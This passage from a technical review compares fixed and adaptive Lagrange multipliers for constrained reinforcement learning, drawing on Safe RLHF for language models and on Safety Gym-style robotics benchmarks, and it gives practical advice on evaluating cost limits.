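Pandit and colleagues argue that language model training should drop the adaptive multiplier. Their method, Certifiable Safe RLHF, combines the hinge penalty at a fixed λ with the usual KL penalty. They object that adaptive updates make training unstable and need tuning. They also object that the guarantees cover only an average over training, which developers cannot turn into a single large model. Their method replaces Safe RLHF's cost model with a classifier that is trained only on safe and unsafe labels and outputs a probability of harm.

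The point about averages holds for the basic update. But with a KL penalty and an unrestricted policy, the ordinary Lagrangian at λ* also has a unique maximiser, which is feasible, so a fixed multiplier can have a guarantee too.

The paper's theorem on the hinge applies when rewards lie between −R_max and R_max and λ ≥ R_max/ε. It states that the best policy for the hinge objective then exceeds the limit by at most ε and has at least as high an expected reward as the best feasible policy. The proof assumes that the best feasible policy has a non-negative expected reward. Without that assumption, the argument requires λ ≥ 2R_max/ε.

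The exact penalty argument given earlier is stronger. It applies here because the KL-regularised problem over unrestricted distributions has no duality gap under Slater's condition, so any λ above λ* is enough, however small ε is. A designer could combine the two approaches by estimating λ* from stored responses, as Huang and colleagues do, and setting the hinge weight well above it.

Pandit and colleagues use λ = 20 in their experiments and list the threshold as −0.4 or −0.5. No probability can meet a negative limit, so with these values the hinge in the printed formula would never switch off. Safe RLHF's code settings use the opposite sign for its offset, and under that convention the limits would be 0.4 and 0.5. This reading fits the cut-off of 0.5 that Pandit and colleagues use elsewhere. With a limit of 0.5, the violation cannot exceed 0.5, so the theorem is informative at λ = 20 only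 if R_max is below 10.

With λ between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers, stayed unsafe. With λ = 30, the cost model classified all responses as safe, but many became much less helpful.

Noise in the hinge probably contributes to this. The algorithm applies the hinge to the average cost of a small batch, with a listed size of four per processor. Suppose 30% of responses are harmful with cost 1, the rest have cost 0, and the limit is 0.4. The policy is within the limit, but about 35% of batches of four contain at least two harmful responses and trigger the penalty. A larger λ then makes the policy more cautious than the limit requires, as with the noisy hinge in the two-action example.

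### Separating the penalty from the cost model

Pandit and colleagues trained four models to separate the effect of the hinge from that of the new cost model. Human evaluators judged the models' responses to the researchers' own prompts and to the 200 prompts in JailbreakBench, a public test.

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe, own prompts | Safe and helpful, own prompts | Safe, JailbreakBench | Safe and helpful, JailbreakBench |
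|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive | 64.0% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed hinge | 70.3% | 63.0% | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| New classifier | Adaptive | 75.3% | 65.6% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New classifier | Fixed hinge | 93.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% | 85.5% |

On JailbreakBench, the hinge raised the share of safe responses by 10.5 percentage points with the old cost model and 20.5 with the new one. WildGuard, a safety classifier from another research group, ranked the four models in the same order. These results are the best evidence in language model alignment that a fixed penalty can outperform an adaptive one.

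It does not settle the question, because Safe RLHF's update is only one adaptive rule and has no proportional term or other damping. The new classifier also compresses cost into the range 0 to 1, so a fair test would retune the step size of λ for it, but the paper lists settings only for the hinge method. In a wider comparison on 1,172 prompts, human judges preferred the full new method to Safe RLHF by a smaller margin, with win rates of 54% for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness.

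Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that the right λ depends on the task, and suggest adaptive but stable rules as future work. For now, the hinge suits a developer who can do a few training runs to choose λ. An adaptive rule is more attractive if the limit or the cost model changes often.

### Applying the multiplier at inference time

A developer can also apply a multiplier when the model generates a response, without further training. The developer draws N responses from the reference model and chooses one with probability proportional to exp((r − λc)/β). As N grows, the distribution of the chosen response approaches π_λ. Changes to λ take effect immediately, so an operator could raise it for a sensitive application or update it from measured costs.

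Pandit and colleagues use a hinge version, which picks the candidate with the highest r − λ max(0, c − d). This applies the limit to each response separately, so a very safe answer to one user cannot offset a harmful answer to another. With ten candidates for each of 80 prompts, 76 of the chosen responses were safe and 73 were both safe and helpful. When the same method chose from Safe RLHF's responses, 49 were safe and 44 were both safe and helpful.

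Selection fails when no candidate is safe, so the system needs a fallback, such as a fixed refusal. If each response to an ordinary prompt has a 30% chance of being safe, all ten candidates are unsafe about 3% of the time. If a jailbreak prompt lowers that chance to 5%, all ten are unsafe about 60% of the time. Drawing more candidates helps, but it takes more computation and raises the chance of selecting a harmful response that the cost model wrongly scores as safe.

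### When the cost model is wrong

All these methods measure harm with a learned model, so a policy can satisfy the constraint and still produce harmful responses if that model misjudges them. People also often disagree about harm. Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed on safety comparisons 66.5% of the time, higher than the 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. The cost models correctly classified between 85% and 96% of test responses as safe or unsafe.

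Pandit and colleagues found a much lower accuracy for Safe RLHF's cost model, 58% on 1,000 examples from its test data. The model flagged all 534 unsafe responses but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. Differences in the model version or the cut-off may explain the gap between the two papers. Pandit and colleagues attribute the errors to sensitivity to alarming words and to the use of rankings, which can raise the cost of a safe response that is slightly less harmless than another. Their numerical example of the ranking problem omits comparisons with unsafe responses, which would lower the cost again. Their own classifier, trained on the same data, flagged 22 safe responses and missed 8 unsafe ones.

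Such errors change how many harmful responses the limit allows. Suppose a developer allows the cost model to flag at most 10% of responses. A cost model with the old model's error rates would flag about 91% of responses even if all of them were safe, so λ would rise without bound and the language model would learn to avoid anything that looks suspicious. With the new classifier's error rates, the limit would allow only about 5.6% of responses to be harmful, which is stricter than intended.

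Training can also change the error rates, because it favours responses that score well, including harmful ones that the cost model misses. If the classifier eventually caught only half of the harmful responses, the same 10% limit would allow almost 12% of responses to be harmful. The measured cost would still meet the limit, so λ would not rise.

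## Testing whether the multiplier has done its job

A multiplier can bring the measured cost down to the limit and still leave a useless policy. When Ray and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with PPO and an adaptive multiplier, the excess cost fell to about 2% of what the robot incurred without a constraint, but the return also fell to practically zero. A designer therefore has to compare the cost with the limit, and the return with that of other policies at a similar cost.

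### From Safety Gym to faster benchmarks

That robot belongs to Safety Gym, the 2019 suite of simulated tasks whose design later tests followed. Its 18 constrained environments combine three robots, three tasks (reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box) and two densities of obstacles. Ray and colleagues set a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. They measured the final return, the final cost and the cost rate, which is the total cost accumulated during training divided by the number of steps. They ranked every agent that broke the limit below every agent that met it.

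The main finding was that PPO with an adaptive multiplier reduced cost much more than constrained policy optimization (CPO), which calculates a new penalty from scratch at each update. Averaged over the 18 environments, PPO with an adaptive multiplier removed 97% of the excess cost of unconstrained PPO, while CPO removed only about 40%. OpenAI called this a surprise, because an earlier paper had found the opposite. The experiments included no fixed penalty weights, so they did not test whether λ has to adapt. They also used hand-tuned settings and only three runs per environment.

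Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) point out that Safety Gym's training code was no longer maintained and relied on an obsolete version of TensorFlow. Safety Gymnasium replaced Safety Gym and, according to project notes mirrored on Ecosyste.ms, added an official version of the speed-limit tasks that researchers had been building themselves. *GUARD* (2023) widened the choice of robots, obstacles and algorithms.

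In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) moved both simulation and training onto graphics processors. Their full set of experiments took two weeks on one processor, and they estimate that the same experiments would have taken close to a year with Safety Gymnasium. The extra speed makes repeated runs and sweeps over many settings practical.

### A sweep over fixed multipliers

Spoor and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of fixed and adaptive multipliers. The March 2026 revision of their paper uses eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, some about navigation and some about running under a speed limit. On each task, they trained PPO ten times with each of 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10. They also tested adapting the multiplier with the basic gradient update and with a proportional-integral (PI) rule, at two cost limits per task (25 and 10 for navigation, 25 and 400 for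 running). The fixed-multiplier sweep accounts for 2,000 of the study's 2,480 runs.

The sweep gives two kinds of curve. The first plots final return and final cost against λ, and λ* is the value at which the smoothed cost curve crosses the limit. The second plots return against cost, with one point for each λ. It is a measured version of the trade-off curve, so the steeper it is at the limit, the more restrictive the limit is.

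Because λ* is the slope of this curve, it depends on the task and the limit. The revised study rescales the cost gradient, as Stooke and colleagues did, to reduce the effect of reward units. In theory, this rescaling makes λ* equal to 1 wherever the limit binds. The measured values still varied, probably in part because of noisy gradient estimates and finite training.

Rescaling also makes the weight on the original cost change as the agent learns, so the fixed runs differ from training on r − λc with a constant λ. With exact gradients, any λ below 1 would keep raising the return until the return's gradient vanished, and any λ above 1 would keep lowering the cost until one of the two gradients vanished. A sweep over λ would then show a sudden jump at 1 instead of a gradual trade-off.

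### No update rule wins everywhere

Across 16 settings (eight tasks with two limits each), the gradient update had the highest mean return among the methods that met the limit in seven, the PI rule in six and the fixed multiplier in two. No method met the limit in the remaining setting, Goal with a limit of 25. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no update rule is consistently best. A lead of one setting is no reason to prefer the gradient update to the PI rule. The fixed multiplier did worse than both, even though finding λ* had taken 250 training runs per task.

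The fixed multiplier failed most clearly on Ant, a four-legged running robot. At a cost limit of 25, its mean return was about −2,602, with a spread of 6,697 across runs. This mean may not be close to the return of any individual run. For example, six runs that returned 3,000 and four that returned −11,000 would have nearly the same mean and a similar spread. The gradient update returned 3,387, but its mean cost of 27.75 was over the limit, so the PI rule had the best result within the limit.

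On Circle, where a robot earns reward for moving in a circle, the fixed multiplier used less than 5 of the 25 units of cost allowed, while the PI rule used about 23. This is surprising because λ* was defined as the value at which the cost should be 25. Smoothing may explain the difference, since a smoothed curve can pass through costs that no run had. In the two-action example, a run at λ = 0.9 has a cost of 1 and a run at λ = 1.1 has a cost of 0. A straight line between these points crosses the limit of 0.4 at λ = 1.02, but an agent trained at 1.02 always goes slow and has a cost of 0.

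The fixed multiplier came first in two settings, Circle with a limit of 10 and HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) with a limit of 400. On Circle, changing only the limit changed whether it came first, so a designer who had tested either limit alone would have drawn the wrong general conclusion.

### How the conclusion changed between versions

The October 2025 version was more favourable to adaptive multipliers. It covered four navigation tasks at a single cost limit of 25, without gradient rescaling. The gradient update matched the best fixed multiplier on Circle and Goal and earned a higher return on Button and Push. Spoor and colleagues attributed this advantage to the order of training, in which the adaptive runs first increased reward and then corrected the cost, while the fixed runs were conservative throughout.

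That version also compared the gradient update with the PI rule. The table gives the highest return achieved while the cost was within the limit, and the percentage of training spent over the limit after first reaching it.

| Task | Best return, gradient | Best return, PI | Over the limit, gradient | Over the limit, PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 | 47.82 | 44.7% | 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.76 | Never reached the limit | 47.3% | Never reached the limit |
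| Button | 5.23 | 4.17 | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 | 3.63 | 20.8% | 2.2% |

The PI rule probably failed on Goal because its gains, both 0.0001, were too small. The fixed multipliers for Goal were mostly between 4 and 7.5, which suggests that λ* was in that range. At an average excess of 25, the running total would add 0.0025 to λ per round, so reaching λ = 4 would take 1,600 rounds, or 32 million steps. The runs with fixed multipliers lasted only 10 million steps.

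The revised study used the same two gains, started λ at 1, and again tested only one PI setting, so it gives little evidence of how well a tuned controller would do. Almost all of its runs used PPO. A preliminary test on Circle with soft actor-critic produced a return-cost curve of a different shape, and PPO had the better trade-off. A designer who changes the algorithm therefore needs a new reference curve, even for the same task.

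### One fixed weight for 24 environments

Tomilin and colleagues ran a different test, in which the fixed penalty had an untuned weight of 1 on every task. Their benchmark has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the mean cost over ten runs was below 25.

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 1 | 88% | 38% | 25% |
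| Gradient update | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| PID rule | 100% | 50% | 88% |

The single weight was too low for some tasks and too high for others. On the easiest block-pushing task, its mean cost was 151. On the easiest task with a speed limit, its cost was 1, and its reward was about 9% lower than that of the gradient update, which had a cost of 12.

The percentages don't show the size of the violations. At Level 2, the PID rule exceeded the limit on four tasks, but its mean cost was never above 26.5. The fixed weight exceeded it on five, with mean costs from 34 to 333. A pass mark of exactly 25 counts these failures equally. It also penalizes any method that works as intended, because a policy whose true cost equals the limit will have a measured cost slightly over it about half the time.

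The gradient update was the safest method overall, but it had the highest return among safe methods in only two of the 24 environments. A version of the hinge penalty with an adaptive weight led in eight. On seven of the eight Level 1 tasks, however, it exceeded the limit during training by at least as much as any other constrained method that the researchers tracked.

### Building a reference curve

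A designer can do a smaller version of this work for a new task. The first step is to train with a few fixed multipliers, such as 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, using the same algorithm and settings as the adaptive run. Each run should be its own point on the chart of return against cost, because averaging the runs or smoothing the curve can hide a jump like the one that probably affected Circle.

Any point on the straight line between two policies' results is also achievable, by choosing between the policies at random for each episode. Suppose one run with a fixed multiplier has a cost of 10 and a return of 12, and another has a cost of 40 and a return of 21. An equal mixture has an average cost of 25 and an average return of 16.5. If the adaptive run has a return of only 14 at a cost of 25, something has gone wrong, because the mixture has a higher average return at the same average cost.

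Tomilin and colleagues' results on the easiest circling task are such a case. The fixed weight achieved a return of 103.8 at a cost of 11.9, while the gradient update achieved a return of 89.9 at a cost of 25.3. The adaptive run therefore failed to find better policies that existed within the cost limit.

A low return may come from poor policy training rather than from the multiplier. On the pushing task, lowering PPO's limit on policy updates from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the return with the gradient update for λ from 25 to 81, while the cost stayed at about 25. The multiplier enforced the cost limit in both cases, so the difference came from policy training. It is therefore worth tuning the ordinary reinforcement learning settings before comparing rules for λ.

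The next step is to repeat the adaptive run at several limits. At least one should bind clearly without being close to the lowest achievable cost, since extreme limits can hide oscillation. Tomilin and colleagues tried limits of 15, 25 and 35 with the gradient update, which adapted to all three. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 lowered the return much more than loosening it to 35 raised it, as expected from a concave trade-off curve. The navigation tasks in the October 2025 study had an almost straight curve, on which a small change in λ can change the policy a lot.

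### How many runs, and which episodes

Two or three runs per setting are rarely enough. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method 20 times and calculated how precise the results would have been with fewer runs. The half-width of the 95% confidence interval was about 90% of the mean with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first three happened to give similar results, so a narrow interval from three runs is weak evidence of reliability.

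The mean cost across runs can also meet the limit when one run is far above it. If nine runs have a cost of 20 and one has a cost of 60, the mean is 24, which is within a limit of 25, but a designer who deploys the tenth policy is using one whose cost is more than twice the limit. Reporting the share of runs that exceed the limit makes this visible.

Episodes within a run need the same treatment, because a policy that meets the limit on average can go far over it in some episodes. For this reason, *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports the probability of safety alongside the mean cost. It sets every baseline's limit to 0 because the method is meant to avoid violations almost entirely. A multiplier that enforces an average limit of 25 has not failed if some episodes exceed 25, but the designer should know how many do.

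The timing of unsafe steps can also matter. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) propose measuring the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps in each episode, averaged over episodes. Twenty-five one-step contacts with a hazard have the same total cost as one stay of 25 steps inside it. If the hazard is heat, the long stay may destroy the robot while the brief contacts do no damage.

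### Counting violations during training

If the agent learns in the real world, violations during training matter too. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the cost rate, which is the total cost divided by the number of training steps, because it counts all harm, including harm within the limit. With a limit of 25 in episodes of 1,000 steps, a cost rate of at most 0.025 means that the average cost per training episode was within the limit. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that large oscillations can have the same cost rate as steady behaviour.

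Tomilin and colleagues instead average the excess over the limit and divide by the limit, counting safe periods as zero, as the strong violation does. With a limit of 25, an agent that alternates between costs of 0 and 50 has the same cost rate as one with a steady cost of 25, but the first scores 0.5 and the second scores 0. A designer can report both the cost rate, to show total harm, and the average excess, to show how well the limit held.

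The second measure distinguishes methods whose final results look alike. On the easiest speed-limit task, the gradient update and the PID rule both finished within the limit but had exceeded it during training. The PID rule had a smaller average excess than the gradient update on every Level 1 task where either broke the limit. This is evidence that the PID rule serves its original purpose, even though it did not reliably improve the final policy.

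### Reading λ beside the cost

Plotting λ below cost on the same time axis shows whether the multiplier caused the outcome. If the cost in a run with λ = 0 is already below the limit, the constraint is slack, and the adaptive run should have λ near zero and about the same return as the λ = 0 run.

Two of the easiest tasks in *CRAX* are of this kind. In one, a walking robot has to avoid patches of ground. Unconstrained PPO returned 8,262 at a cost of 15, and the gradient update returned 8,974 at a cost of 17, but the PID rule returned 4,633 at a cost of 13. Either λ was positive when it should have been zero, or several of the PID runs learned badly for another reason. The final return and cost don't show which explanation is right, but a plot of λ could. Such tasks can reveal a penalty that should not be there, but not whether a method enforces a limit.

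If the constraint binds, λ should settle at a positive value below its cap, with the cost at the limit. Without gradient rescaling, that value should be close to the slope of the reference curve. In the earlier example, the return rises by 9 as the cost rises by 30, so λ should end near 0.3. If it settles at 3 instead, the policy is probably responding poorly to the penalty. If λ is still climbing when training ends, the step size is too small or the run too short, and the final cost is weak evidence of how well the rule works.

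### Training to a stricter limit

Even a multiplier that works as intended only brings the measured average cost to the limit, so a designer may want to train with a lower limit. Spoor and colleagues discuss this option because several of their methods ended slightly over the limit. On Ant, the gradient update exceeded a limit of 25 by 2.75. If it exceeded every limit by that amount, training with a limit of 22 would give a cost of 24.75. But the excess may change with the limit, so the designer has to measure the cost again.

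The margin should also cover uncertainty in the final test. Suppose the cost per episode has a standard deviation of 30. Tomilin and colleagues use 128 test episodes, whose average would then have a standard error of about 2.7. To be 95% confident that the true average is at most 25, the designer needs a measured average below 20.6. With 2,000 test episodes, a measured average of 23.9 is low enough, so more testing can replace part of the margin.

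Spoor and colleagues suggest choosing the best policy from any point in training instead of the last one, which is sensible because the cost oscillates. But if 100 saved policies all have a true cost of 27, about 22 of them will appear by chance to meet a limit of 25 when each is tested on 128 episodes. The designer should therefore choose a policy with one set of episodes and check its cost with another.

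A margin reduces return more when λ* is high. If λ* is 3, for instance, a margin of 5 lowers return by at least 15 units. It may then be better to run more test episodes or damp the multiplier more effectively than to widen the margin.

The stricter limit can change during training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) changes the allowed cost on a schedule and gives the agent its remaining allowance as an input. Combined with a tuned PID multiplier, this method had a lower cost rate on Safety Gym tasks than all the methods it was compared with. The paper also suggests that scheduling may be unnecessary when the limit applies only to the average cost, so scheduling is most worth trying when violations during training do real harm.
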